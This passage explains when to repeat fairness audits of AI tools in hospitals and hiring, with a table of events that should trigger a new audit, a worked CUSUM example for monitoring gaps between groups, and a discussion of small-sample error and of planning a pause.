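*Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) proves that fairness results for AI that generates medical images can fail to hold if someone changes the software settings for the number or timing of the steps that produce each image. It does not estimate how often this happens.

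### When to repeat the audit

New York City requires a new audit of hiring tools every year, but a model can change the day after an audit. A fixed date works better alongside events that trigger an earlier check:

| Trigger | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version, settings or threshold | The full audit, before release |
| New hospital, job or country | Results for each group there |
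| New record system, or new codes for a diagnosis | Missing data, calibration and errors by group |
| A shift in who applies or who gets ill | Selection rates, calibration and errors by group |
| Staff override the tool more often, or for one group | Final decisions as well as recommendations |
| A growing gap in routine monitoring | The full audit, including the cause |

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An recommend a new audit after any change to a hospital's source systems or to the way it defines its data.

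For routine monitoring, Roy and colleagues use a method called CUSUM, which adds up small changes that might each look like chance. If $g_t$ is this month's gap, $g_0$ the usual gap and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + g_t - g_0 - k)$$

Suppose the usual gap in missed cases is 4 percentage points, the allowance is 2, and the alarm goes off when the running total passes 10. If the monthly gap is 5, 8, 9, 10 and then 11 points, the running total is 0, 2, 5, 9 and then 14. The alarm goes off in the fifth month, although a simple limit of 12 points on the monthly gap would not have triggered it.

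A lower alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Roy and colleagues describe their version as a first attempt, not a validated clinical tool. Small groups are the main difficulty. If a hospital sees 20 sepsis cases in a group each quarter and the model catches 80% of them, the margin of error on that quarter's sensitivity is about 18 percentage points. The hospital could combine several quarters or share data with similar hospitals, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden problem.

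An alarm also needs a planned response. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. No standard answer exists, but the hospital or employer can decide in advance how large a gap would justify a pause, who can order one, and how staff would make decisions in the meantime.
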